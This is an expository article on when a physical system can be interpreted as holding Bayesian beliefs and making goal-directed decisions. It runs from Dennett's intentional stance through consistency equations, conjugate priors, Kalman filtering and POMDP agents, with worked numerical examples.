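# Interpreting Physical Systems as Having Beliefs and Making Decisions, and What Must Be Known of Their Dynamics

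## What is it to treat a physical system as having beliefs and making decisions?

An old room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. As the room cools, one metal shrinks more than the other, the strip bends until it touches a contact, and current flows to the boiler. That is enough to explain why the boiler comes on. People also explain the same event by saying that the thermostat believed the room was too cold, wanted it warmer, and so turned on the boiler. Both explanations lead to the same prediction, but the second is in terms of a belief, a goal, and an action that makes sense in light of them, rather than metals, temperatures and currents.

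McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, stress that an account in terms of physics and an account in terms of beliefs and goals are two kinds of explanation for the same system's behaviour. They are not rival hypotheses, and they do not divide systems into two types. The question is when an observer may use the account in terms of beliefs and goals, and how much of the physics the observer must know to decide.

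### The three stances

Most work on the question starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, this observer could predict the move by following the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the printer typed the reply, but Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor".

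An observer who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the computer works as its makers intended. Someone who has the program can work out the move by following its instructions. Often an observer needs to know much less. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works as designed, so if someone fills it with liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics.

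By 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. Human opponents instead worked out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the position on the board, and expected the computer to make it. They were taking the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here is a technical term that refers to the way beliefs and desires are about something, and has little to do with acting on purpose. One person can move between the stances without contradiction, playing against the computer from the intentional stance and repairing it from the physical stance.

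*True Believers* breaks an intentional prediction into steps. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that the object will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. By default, the observer credits the object with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience; a false belief needs a special explanation of how it arose. Desires start from basic ones such as survival and food. So if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer who knows nothing about its brain or its training can still predict which way it will go.

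Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and the stance may narrow the choice to these without picking one. Predictions also fail when the system is less rational than the observer supposed. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as circumstances require.

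In 1971, when Dennett called something an intentional system, he meant only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it worked for predicting its behaviour. Anyone who disliked the word "belief" could speak of "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that "all there is to being a true believer" is being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. On this view, having a particular belief means that the belief occurs in the most predictive interpretation of the system.

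Dennett himself raised the objection that everything would then count as having beliefs, using the lectern in the lecture room as his example. One could credit the lectern with believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. He replied that this interpretation adds no predictive power, because the observer already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

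The reply excludes the lectern, but it depends on what the observer could already predict, which varies between observers. An engineer who understands a thermostat's metal strip gains nothing by attributing beliefs to the thermostat, and a physicist who could compute the motion of every particle in a human body would gain nothing by attributing beliefs to people. Dennett did not accept that people would then stop being believers. He argued that adopting the intentional stance is a free choice, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact, and that a physicist who never adopted it would miss real patterns in human behaviour.

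Dennett also saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. A thermostat has at most a few belief-like states, and they have little specific content, since the same mechanism connected to a water tank would regulate the water level instead of the temperature. If the thermostat had more ways to sense the room and act on it, fewer such substitutions would be possible. Dennett held that there is "no magic moment" in this progression at which real representation begins.

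The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) held that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete listing. The program's state at a given moment may still be hard to observe. A simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about its behaviour. A programmer may also find a fault faster by first diagnosing a false belief and then looking for the code that represents it. McCarthy granted that all of these reasons come from limits on what people can find out and compute.

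One tempting view treats predictive success as a sign of belief without equating the two. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) puts the criterion in this weaker form, saying that if one takes Dennett's idea seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to an AI system is "at least good evidence" that it really is an intentional agent.

### Predicting better, or fitting the physics

Dennett left the comparison between stances informal, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned it into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They set the design stance aside and contrast "devices", which an observer describes directly by how outputs depend on inputs, with "agents", which an observer describes by what they optimise. Each description assigns a probability to the recorded behaviour, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to compare the two.

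Bayes' rule is the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence. Its posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior of one half each. If the recorded behaviour had a probability of 0.06 under the agent descriptions together and 0.02 under the device descriptions, the posterior for "agent" would be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75.

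They also discuss some familiar cases without calculation. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newtonian physics explains why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is better described as an agent. It can play at a high level without searching ahead, and a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

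Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a different test. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which some relevant facts are hidden.) They assume that the observer already knows what happens in the system physically, which they call "admittedly a strong assumption", and they do not compare competing descriptions of it. The observer then checks whether the physical states can be interpreted so that their changes amount to belief updating and decision making.

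| | Predictive test | Consistency test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does treating the system as a rational agent predict its behaviour better than its physics does? | Do the system's known dynamics fit a reading of its states as beliefs and of its outputs as decisions? |
| What the observer needs | Observed behaviour, and descriptions of both kinds to compare | The rule by which the internal states change |
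| What counts against the reading | A physical description that predicts as well or better | A possible change of state that does not match the required change of belief, or an output that is not the best action |

The two tests require nearly opposite kinds of knowledge. The consistency test presupposes the physicist of unlimited powers, whose predictions talk of beliefs could not improve. Most people, by contrast, predict their neighbours quite well from beliefs and desires but could not write down the rule by which a neighbour's brain changes state.

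An example from Dennett, discussed in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), illustrates the difference between the predictive test and the consistency test. Two robots, Ruth and Sally, imitate a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally's program gives the same outputs as Ruth's for the same inputs, but computes them quite differently. Any beliefs an observer ascribes to Mary will predict both robots' actions equally well, so the predictive test does not distinguish them. Stich concludes that describing a system in intentional terms commits us to almost nothing about its inner workings. The consistency test does depend on those workings, so Ruth and Sally might not both pass it under the same reading.

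Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) introduced the idea of a consistent interpretation in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They describe the question of whether a machine fits a given interpretation as "in principle an empirical one", since it depends on the rule governing the machine's internal dynamics, which someone could measure. They add that several interpretations may fit, and that measuring the internal dynamics will not show which one to choose.

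### States, inputs, beliefs and decisions

Checking consistency requires an exact description of the system. Biehl and Virgo use what they call a machine, which consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state for each current state and input. Time moves in steps, with one input at each step.

A crude model of the thermostat has two states, contact open and contact closed, and two inputs, cool air and warm air at the strip. If the contact sticks a little, cool air might close an open contact with probability 0.9 and leave it open with probability 0.1. A full specification gives such a pair of probabilities for each of the four combinations of state and input. In a deterministic machine, every transition probability is 0 or 1.

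Adding an output determined by the present state, with the boiler on when the contact is closed and off when it is open, makes the machine a Moore machine. Biehl and Virgo chose this form because it allows precision, and they note that it covers the digital computers that control most artificial agents. In their test, the machine's states take the place of the physical constituents in Dennett's physical stance. The definition does not specify how detailed those states must be, and "contact open" covers an enormous number of arrangements of atoms.

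A belief, in this setting, is a probability distribution over some hidden fact: a list of the possibilities with a probability for each, adding up to 1. Let the hidden fact be whether the room as a whole is cold, and let a draught sometimes mislead the strip. The air at the strip is cool 80 per cent of the time if the room is cold, and 20 per cent of the time if it is warm. Starting from a prior of 0.5 that the room is cold, one step of cool air gives

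P(cold room | cool air) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

This posterior becomes the prior for the next step. If the room stays as it is and the draughts are independent, more cool air raises the probability to about 0.94, and warm air brings it back to 0.5.

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to update the observer's own opinion about the system. The consistency test instead applies the rule to the beliefs that the observer attributes to the system, and requires the system's physical state to change as those beliefs do. A state that stands for 0.5 must change, on cool air, into a state that stands for 0.8. The sticky contact fails this test because cool air leaves it open one time in ten, and the same open state would then have to stand for 0.5 before the input and 0.8 after it.

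A decision is an action that is best given the current belief and an attributed goal, which Biehl and Virgo express as numerical rewards. Suppose heating a cold room has a reward of 1, heating a warm room has a reward of −2 because it wastes fuel, and leaving the boiler off has a reward of 0. If the system believes with probability 0.5 that the room is cold, turning the boiler on has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so leaving it off is better. At a probability of 0.8, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so turning it on is better. The full definition also counts discounted future rewards.

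These definitions don't mention consciousness. Dennett already treated chess computers as intentional systems, regardless of what one thought about their consciousness or moral standing. Theorists still dispute whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or merely behave, in some ways, as if they were. McGregor and colleagues take no side. They argue that even if the sceptics are right that a thermostat lacks something important, it is worth having a theory of the sense in which it behaves like an agent.

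The formal notion of belief is also narrower than Dennett's everyday one. He expected the intentional strategy to work imperfectly, because nobody is perfectly rational or remembers everything. Biehl and Virgo require exact updating by Bayes' rule. A reasoner that only approximates the rule can easily pass Dennett's test, but Biehl and Virgo say their definitions don't cover approximate inference.

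## When do a system's changes of state fit beliefs updated by Bayes' rule?

A thermostat with a sticky contact fails the consistency test because one physical state would have to stand for two different beliefs. The general condition, given by Virgo and colleagues, is that whenever an input can take a machine from one state to another, the belief attributed to the new state must be the result of updating the belief attributed to the old state on that input by Bayes' rule.

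Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, draw this condition as a square, with two routes from a physical state to a new belief. On one route, the observer reads off the belief that the state stands for and then updates it by Bayes' rule. On the other, the observer lets the input change the physical state and then reads off the belief from the new state. The interpretation is consistent if both routes end at the same belief for every input that the original belief had not ruled out.

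### What the observer adds to the machine

The definition of a consistent interpretation takes only three things from the machine: its states, its inputs and its transition probabilities. The transition probability γ(y′ | y, s) is the chance that the machine passes to state y′ if it is in state y and receives input s. The machine usually sits inside a larger world that produces its inputs, but the definition doesn't refer to that world.

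The observer adds an interpretation map and an attributed model. The interpretation map assigns a belief to each state. ψ(h | y) is the probability that a machine in state y gives to the hidden possibility h. In the thermostat example's draughty room, the possibilities are "cold" and "warm", and the map might assign one state a probability of 0.8 for "cold". Both ψ and γ take in the machine's state and return probabilities, but γ describes chance events in the machine, while ψ describes only how strongly the machine believes something.

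The attributed model is the observer's account of how, from the machine's point of view, the world works. If the hidden state is now h, then κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that it becomes h′ and that the machine receives input s in the same step. For the draughty room, the model says that the room stays as it is and that the air at the strip matches it 80 per cent of the time. Biehl and Virgo point out that the hidden states need to exist only in the mathematical sense, as part of the interpretation. (They also let the model depend on the machine's actions, which matters once decisions come in.)

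### The consistency equation

From the interpretation map and the model, an observer can work out what a machine in state y expects to happen next:

P(h′, s | y) = the sum, over every h, of κ(h′, s | h) × ψ(h | y).

This multiplies each hidden possibility's present probability by the chance that it leads to both h′ and s, then adds up the results. Summing these joint probabilities over every h′ gives P(s | y), the probability the machine assigns to receiving s next.

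When there are finitely many states, inputs and hidden possibilities, the consistency equation of Virgo and colleagues says:

if γ(y′ | y, s) > 0, then P(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) × ψ(h′ | y′) for every h′.

The condition γ(y′ | y, s) > 0 means that the machine really can pass from y to y′ on input s. On the left is the probability, before the input arrives, that s will come and that the hidden state will be h′. On the right is the probability of s multiplied by the belief in h′ afterwards. Dividing both sides by P(s | y) turns the equation into Bayes' rule:

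ψ(h′ | y′) = P(h′, s | y) / P(s | y).

The undivided form is the official one, because P(s | y) may be zero.

Sometimes the hidden fact never changes, and then the model only has to say how probable each input is under each hypothesis. If φ(s | h) is that probability, the equation becomes

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = P(s | y) × ψ(h | y′).

This equation matches the textbook identity p(h) × p(s | h) = p(s) × p(h | s) term by term. The textbook defines p(h | s) by dividing one probability by another, whereas here the posterior is whatever belief the interpretation map assigns to the machine's new state. The two might differ, so the equation tests whether they agree.

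A machine whose state changes at random can still fit beliefs updated by Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo note that when an input could lead to several next states, all of them must represent the same posterior (again setting aside inputs that the belief had ruled out). The sticky contact broke this rule regardless of how often it stuck, because the equation depends only on which transitions are possible.

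Virgo and colleagues use the word "reasoner" for a machine together with one consistent interpretation of it, so the same machine with another interpretation is a different reasoner.

### A counter that weighs two hypotheses

One of their examples is a counter that stores an integer k. An input of +1 raises k by 1 and an input of −1 lowers it by 1, so k records how many more +1s than −1s have arrived.

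They interpret the counter as working out which of two sources is producing its inputs. The first source gives +1 with probability 3/4, and the second gives +1 with probability 1/4. Under the attributed model the source never changes, and each input is independent of the others. The belief that the source is the first one is

ψ(first source | k) = 3^k / (1 + 3^k).

(The formula printed in the preprint's appendix contains a slip, since its two probabilities add up to one half.)

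| State k | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the first source | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.964 |

Suppose the counter is at 1 and receives +1. The belief before the input is 0.75, and Bayes' rule gives

P(first source | +1) = (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9.

The counter has moved to 2, which stands for a belief of 0.9, so this transition fits Bayes' rule. If the input had been −1, the rule would have given 0.1875 / 0.375 = 0.5, which is the belief at k = 0.

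We can check all of the counter's infinitely many states at once by writing beliefs as odds. A belief of 3^k / (1 + 3^k) is the same as odds of 3^k to 1 in favour of the first source. Since +1 is three times as probable from the first source as from the second, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 when +1 arrives, giving 3^(k+1) to 1, the odds at state k + 1. In the same way, −1 divides the odds by 3 and takes the counter down one state. The same argument holds, with powers of 4, if the draughty room's 80 and 20 per cent replace 3/4 and 1/4.

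If every single step fits Bayes' rule, any sequence of steps does too. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and receives five +1s and three −1s in some order. It ends at 2, which stands for 0.9. Applying Bayes' rule to all eight inputs at once gives 3⁵ / (3⁵ + 3³) = 243/270, which is also 0.9. Virgo and colleagues prove this agreement for deterministic machines in general, and they expect it to hold for random ones too.

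A small change to the mechanism can break the interpretation. Suppose the counter cannot go above 2, so a further +1 leaves it there. Bayes' rule requires the belief to rise from 0.9 to 0.964, but the state still stands for 0.9. The interpretation fails because of this one transition, even though all the others still fit Bayes' rule.

### Inputs that the belief had ruled out

Another example is a system with only three states and two inputs, s1 and s2. In the model attributed to it, there are two hypotheses, h1 and h2, and the world always sends s1 if h1 is true and s2 if h2 is true.

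| State | Attributed belief | On input s1 | On input s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | h1 and h2 each 0.5 | Moves to "sure of h1" | Moves to "sure of h2" |
| Sure of h1 | h1 has probability 1 | Stays | Moves at random |
| Sure of h2 | h2 has probability 1 | Moves at random | Stays |

In the uncertain state, the joint probability of h1 and s1 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the total probability of s1 is also 0.5. The posterior for h1 is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which matches the machine's move to the state interpreted as certainty in h1. Further s1s change neither the belief nor the state.

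When a machine is sure of h1, the attributed model gives s2 zero probability. If the machine receives s2 anyway, the ordinary formula for the posterior would divide zero by zero. In the consistency equation, P(h′, s2 | y) and P(s2 | y) are both zero, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 × ψ(h′ | y′), which is true whatever belief the next state stands for. The interpretation therefore remains consistent whichever state the machine moves to, even if it moves at random.

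Virgo and colleagues define a subjectively impossible input as one to which the attributed belief gives probability zero. The system may well receive such an input anyway, and the interpretation then puts no constraint on how the system's state changes. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction. For Biehl and Virgo, this freedom makes sense because an interpretation on which an input can't occur should imply nothing about what happens when it does.

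This exemption covers only inputs to which the state attaches probability 0. The probabilities that a state attaches to its next input add up to 1, so at least one input is always subjectively possible, and the equation constrains how the machine responds to it. Inputs that are unlikely but possible are not exempt. Suppose that, under the model, h1 produced s2 one time in a hundred. A machine that was sure of h1 would then have to remain sure of it on receiving s2, because evidence that was considered possible can't change a probability of exactly 1. The random jump, which was allowed under the original model, would now count against the interpretation.

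Virgo and colleagues describe their rule as the minimal assumption and list several stricter ones, each of which would give a slightly different notion of interpretation. An observer could leave some states without a belief, so that the posterior after an impossible input is undefined. Another condition could require beliefs to make sense even after such an input. Or the definition could allow only models under which every input is possible.

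### Conjugate priors

Statisticians had already been using the same arrangement to reduce computation. A belief about an unknown quantity can be a complicated curve, and recalculating the whole curve after every observation takes work. If the posterior always belongs to the same family of curves as the prior, a program needs to store only the few numbers that pick out one member of the family. A family with this property is called a conjugate prior for the model.

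Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that keeps two counts, i for inputs of +1 and j for inputs of −1, each starting from at least 1. They interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin. The hidden fact is h, the coin's probability of giving +1, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The state (i, j) stands for a belief whose density is proportional to

h^(i−1) × (1 − h)^(j−1).

This is the Beta distribution, and its average is i / (i + j). In state (1, 1), every bias is equally plausible. If +1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h, which raises the first exponent by one, and the count i also goes up by one. The machine is now in state (2, 1), and the average estimate of h has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The machine only adds 1 to a number, and the calculus that justifies the new belief is found only in the interpretation.

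The second count allows more varied beliefs than the difference counter could support. The average estimate is 1/2 in both (1, 1) and (10, 10), but the belief in (10, 10) is much firmer, so a further +1 moves the average to 2/3 from (1, 1) and only to 11/21, or about 0.52, from (10, 10).

For a deterministic machine and a fixed hidden fact, the consistency equation is the one Bart Jacobs had used to define conjugate priors, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. Every conjugate prior in a statistics textbook therefore gives an example of a machine with a consistent interpretation. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that a statistician starts from a model and looks for a convenient way to update, whereas someone interpreting a physical system starts from the updates and asks whether they fit any model and assignment of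 beliefs.

### Tracking a fact that changes

The coin's bias and the counter's source stay the same throughout, and learning about such a fixed fact is Bayesian inference in the narrow sense. Often the hidden fact changes while the evidence comes in, as a moving vehicle's position does, and Bayesian filtering handles this case. After each input, the belief must be about the current hidden state, so the update must combine the evidence with the model of how the state may have changed.

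Suppose that the model gives the draughty room a 10 per cent chance of switching between cold and warm at each step, just before the air reaches the strip. A belief of 0.8 that the room was cold first becomes a belief of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 that it is cold now. Cool air then raises this to

(0.8 × 0.74) / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) ≈ 0.92.

If the room could not change, the result would have been 0.94. The gap grows with more evidence. During an unbroken run of cool air, the belief approaches 1 for a fixed room but levels off at about 0.96 for a changeable one, because the room might have just switched.

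The order of the inputs also begins to matter. Virgo (2023) notes in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* that a Bayesian reasoner learning about a fixed fact reaches the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in. The difference counter does the same, since +1 then −1 leaves it in the same state as −1 then +1. In the changeable room, someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 that the room is cold ends at about 0.42 after meeting cool air and then warm air, but at about 0.58 after meeting them in the reverse order, because the later reading carries more weight.

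Whether a system's changes of state fit Bayes' rule can depend on the model attributed to it. A thermostat contact that doesn't stick always closes in cool air and always opens in warm air. An observer might interpret "closed" as a belief of 0.8 that the room is cold and "open" as a belief of 0.2. This interpretation fails under a model in which the room never changes, because a second step of cool air should raise the belief from 0.8 to 0.94, but the contact simply stays closed. The interpretation works under a model in which the room becomes cold or warm afresh at every step, with equal chances. Earlier readings are then irrelevant, so each step of cool air gives exactly 0.8 and each step of warm air gives exactly 0.2. This matches the contact, whose state depends only on the last reading.

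The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the best-known method for tracking a changing quantity and a standard tool of control engineering. It applies when the hidden state changes by a linear rule with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise and the measurements have the same kind of error. If the belief starts as a bell curve, it remains one, so the filter has to store only the curve's centre and spread. When it tracks several quantities, it stores their averages and a table of how their uncertainties relate.

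Suppose the filter's state is the pair (10, 3), which stands for the belief that a vehicle is at about 10 metres, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 3. Between readings the vehicle drifts at random, which raises the variance by 1, to 4. A sensor whose error also has a variance of 4 then reads 12 metres. The prediction and the reading are equally reliable, so the new estimate is halfway between them, at 11, and the variance falls to 2. A consistent filter must therefore move from (10, 3) to (11, 2) when it receives this reading.

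Virgo shows how the Kalman filter fits the definition: the interpretation map sends each stored pair to its bell curve. He also notes that Kalman first derived the filter as a way of minimising error, although people have long known that it can be derived from Bayes' rule. Both derivations give the same updates, so a filter designed only to minimise error would still pass the consistency test.

### Consistent beliefs can be false

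The consistency equation does not specify where the inputs really come from. Virgo and colleagues left this out on purpose, because a reasoner's beliefs may be consistent but wrong. A system that draws sound conclusions in one environment may also move to another where the same inferences mislead it, without any change in its internal dynamics.

For example, suppose someone feeds the difference counter the results of a fair coin, with heads as +1 and tails as −1. Both of its hypotheses are now false, since they put the chance of heads at three-quarters and one-quarter, and the true chance is one-half. After 100 tosses the counter will on average be about 8 steps away from zero. At k = 8, the attributed belief in the first source is 6561/6562, or more than 99.98 per cent. Further tosses may well take the counter back through zero and on to values where the attributed belief in the second source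 is close to 1. Every one of these changes follows Bayes' rule exactly under the attributed model.

The model can also be wrong about how the inputs depend on one another. If the inputs alternate between +1 and −1, each can be predicted from the one before. But the counter goes back and forth between 0 and 1, and the belief between 0.5 and 0.75, for as long as the inputs last. On this interpretation, the machine can't detect the pattern because its model treats each input as independent of the others.

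The equation does not restrict the starting point either. If someone set the counter to 5 before any input arrived, it would begin with a belief of 243/244 in the first source, without any evidence, and would update consistently from there. Consistency therefore requires only that each later belief follow from the earlier one. The first belief and the model may still be inaccurate.

### Belief updating from a construction on automata

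So far, Bayes' rule has been a standard that the observer applies to the machine. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) shows that the same updates also follow from a general construction in computer science, originally developed for a purpose unrelated to beliefs.

An automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes state as it goes. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same state and symbol may allow several next states. Removing this ambiguity is called determinisation. The classical method, which dates from 1959, replaces the automaton with a new one whose states are sets of the old states. If the old automaton could pass from A to either B or C on some symbol, the new one passes from {A} to {B, C}. On the next symbol, it moves to the set of all states that the old automaton could reach from B or C. The new automaton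 always has only one possible next state, and its current state lists all the states the old one might be in.

Later work extended determinisation to machines whose transitions are random. The new states are probability distributions over the old ones, so they look like beliefs. Whether they change according to Bayes' rule depends on how the machine produces its outputs.

The draughty room can itself be treated as a machine whose hidden states are "cold" and "warm" and whose output is the air at the strip. A random version of a Moore machine can describe it by giving, for each hidden state, the probabilities of the outputs and, separately, the probabilities of the next states. Determinisation then averages each set of probabilities separately. Starting from an even chance that the room is cold, it gives cool air a probability of 0.5 and keeps the probability of a cold room at 0.5 forever,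 because it never takes account of the air that actually came. This is right when only the output after the last symbol matters, as when an automaton must accept or reject a word.

The other way is to describe the room as a Mealy machine, which produces its output and its next state together, so that a single set of probabilities covers every combination of the two. Averaging from an even chance now gives:

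| | Cool air | Warm air |
|---|---|---|
| Room is cold | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Room is warm | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Determinisation splits this table into the probability of each output and the probabilities of the next states given each output. Cool air has a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Given cool air, the probability that the room is cold is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, the same as Bayes' rule gave for the thermostat. Baltieri and Virgo prove that determinisation matches Bayes' rule for every such machine, provided that each step has finitely many possible outcomes.

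They explain the difference by pointing to what each construction has to predict. Someone trying to control a system sees each output as it comes and may choose the next input in response. To get the probabilities of whole sequences of outputs right, the new machine has to account for the output that has just occurred, and the natural way to do so is to condition on it by Bayes' rule.

Their theorem is about probabilities, but the same construction also applies to machines described only by what is possible. The update then keeps only the next states that could have occurred with the observed output. In their 2025 paper, Virgo and colleagues use these simpler beliefs and also allow the system to forget. If a detective suspects three people and a clue clears one of them, the new state may stand for the two remaining suspects or for all three, but not for only one. The probabilistic definition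 of 2021 requires the new belief to equal the posterior exactly, so it doesn't allow forgetting.

Determinisation produces an ideal machine whose states are themselves beliefs. Virgo connects this ideal machine to physical ones, such as a counter or metal strip, whose states are not beliefs. A physical machine has a consistent interpretation when its states can be matched to states of the ideal machine so that, after any input, the two machines are again in matching states. For the two-source problem, the ideal machine has a state for every probability from 0 to 1. The difference counter's states match only some of these, such as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but each input moves the counter to the state that matches the ideal machine's new probability.

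## When do they also fit decisions made for a goal?

The difference counter can be interpreted as having beliefs about two hypotheses about its source, but it takes no actions based on them. Biehl and Virgo do not yet count such a machine as an agent, because it has no goal and no actions that could serve one. They add both using a standard problem from control theory, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A machine passes their extended test if its states stand for consistently updated beliefs about the hidden facts of some POMDP and its output in each state is the best action for that belief.

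### Choosing when some facts are hidden

A POMDP consists of sets of hidden states, actions and inputs, together with a model and a reward function. In the draughty room, the hidden states are "cold" and "warm", the actions are "boiler on" and "boiler off", and the inputs are cool and warm air at the strip. The model now depends on the action. It gives the probability κ(h′, s | h, a) that the hidden state becomes h′ and the input is s, if the current hidden state is h and the action is a. The reward function gives a number r(h, a) for taking action a in hidden state h.

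Nobody solving the problem can see the hidden state, so they work with a belief about it, known as a belief state. After each action and input, Bayes' rule gives the next belief state. Suppose that one step of heating turns a cold room warm half the time, and that the present belief in "cold" is 0.8. With the boiler on, the belief that the room is cold after the heating falls to 0.4, and cool air then raises it to

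(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

If the boiler had been off, the same cool air would have raised the belief from 0.8 to 0.94. So a machine's most recent action affects what it should conclude from an input.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Hansen notes in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* that the belief state summarises everything in the past that matters for choosing the best action. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions without a separate record of earlier inputs.

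Biehl and Virgo define the goal as maximizing the expected total of discounted rewards over an infinite future. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When β is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

The best total that anyone can expect from a belief b is its optimal value, V(b). It satisfies the Bellman equation:

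V(b) = the largest, over all actions a, of [R(b, a) + β × the sum, over all inputs s, of P(s | b, a) × V(b after a and s)].

- R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, which is r(h, a) averaged over the hidden states with the probabilities in b.
- P(s | b, a) is the probability of input s after action a, given the belief b.
- "b after a and s" is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after that action and input, and V of it is the best total from there on.

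The bracket is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The optimal policy, π*, is to take the action that makes this value largest. V appears on both sides, so solving the equation means finding a whole function that satisfies it, which can take a lot of computation.

The equation also accounts for the value of finding things out. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gain information, since most actions do both. A robot that stops to ask the way also arrives later, and one that drives into a wall also learns that it is in a dead end. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be optimal if the belief it leads to allows better choices later.

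### The definition

One machine that solves a given POMDP has the belief states themselves as its states. Each input moves it to the belief given by Bayes' rule, and it outputs the action that π* assigns to its current belief. It is a Moore machine because its output depends only on its current state. Biehl and Virgo think it reasonable to call such a machine a rational agent. Their definition extends this to machines whose states only stand for beliefs, as the counter's integers did.

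Let ω(y) be the output of a Moore machine in state y, and let ψ(y) be the belief that the interpretation map assigns to that state. An observer can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold:

1. The beliefs satisfy the consistency equation under the POMDP's model, with the machine's output ω(y) as the action.
2. In every state y, the output is the optimal action for the attributed belief, so that ω(y) = π*(ψ(y)).

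Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine and the POMDP together so, as with a reasoner, the same machine paired with a different POMDP would be a different agent.

The two conditions have to work together because the optimal policy comes from the Bellman equation, which evaluates future outcomes on the assumption that beliefs will change in a particular way. If the machine's beliefs changed in some other way, its outputs could be optimal for future beliefs that its own states would never represent. Biehl and Virgo rule this out in Proposition 1. They show that if a machine satisfies the definition and receives a subjectively possible input, every state it might move to represents exactly the belief that the solution of the POMDP requires after the optimal action and that input.

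For a subjectively possible input, the consistency equation reduces to Bayes' rule as before, but now with ω(y) as the action. By the second condition, ω(y) is the optimal action for the belief at y, so the update is the same as the one in the Bellman equation. V(ψ(y)) is therefore the optimal value for a machine in state y.

After a subjectively impossible input the machine may still go to any state, but the output condition applies wherever it ends up.

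### Sondik's example

To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a problem that Edward Sondik had solved in the 1970s. As Hansen retells it, the problem concerned a company choosing between a luxury and a standard version of its product without knowing whether consumers preferred its brand. Biehl and Virgo use only the numbers:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that hidden state 1 stays 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
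| Chance that hidden state 2 becomes 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new hidden state is 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new hidden state is 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Payoff in hidden state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff in hidden state 2 | −4 | −3 |

The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the interpretation map reads as the belief that the hidden state is 1. When m is below 0.1188 the output is action 1, and otherwise it is action 2. The machine is deterministic, with a formula for each combination of output and input. After action 1 and input 1, for instance, the new state is

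15 / (6m + 20) − 1/2.

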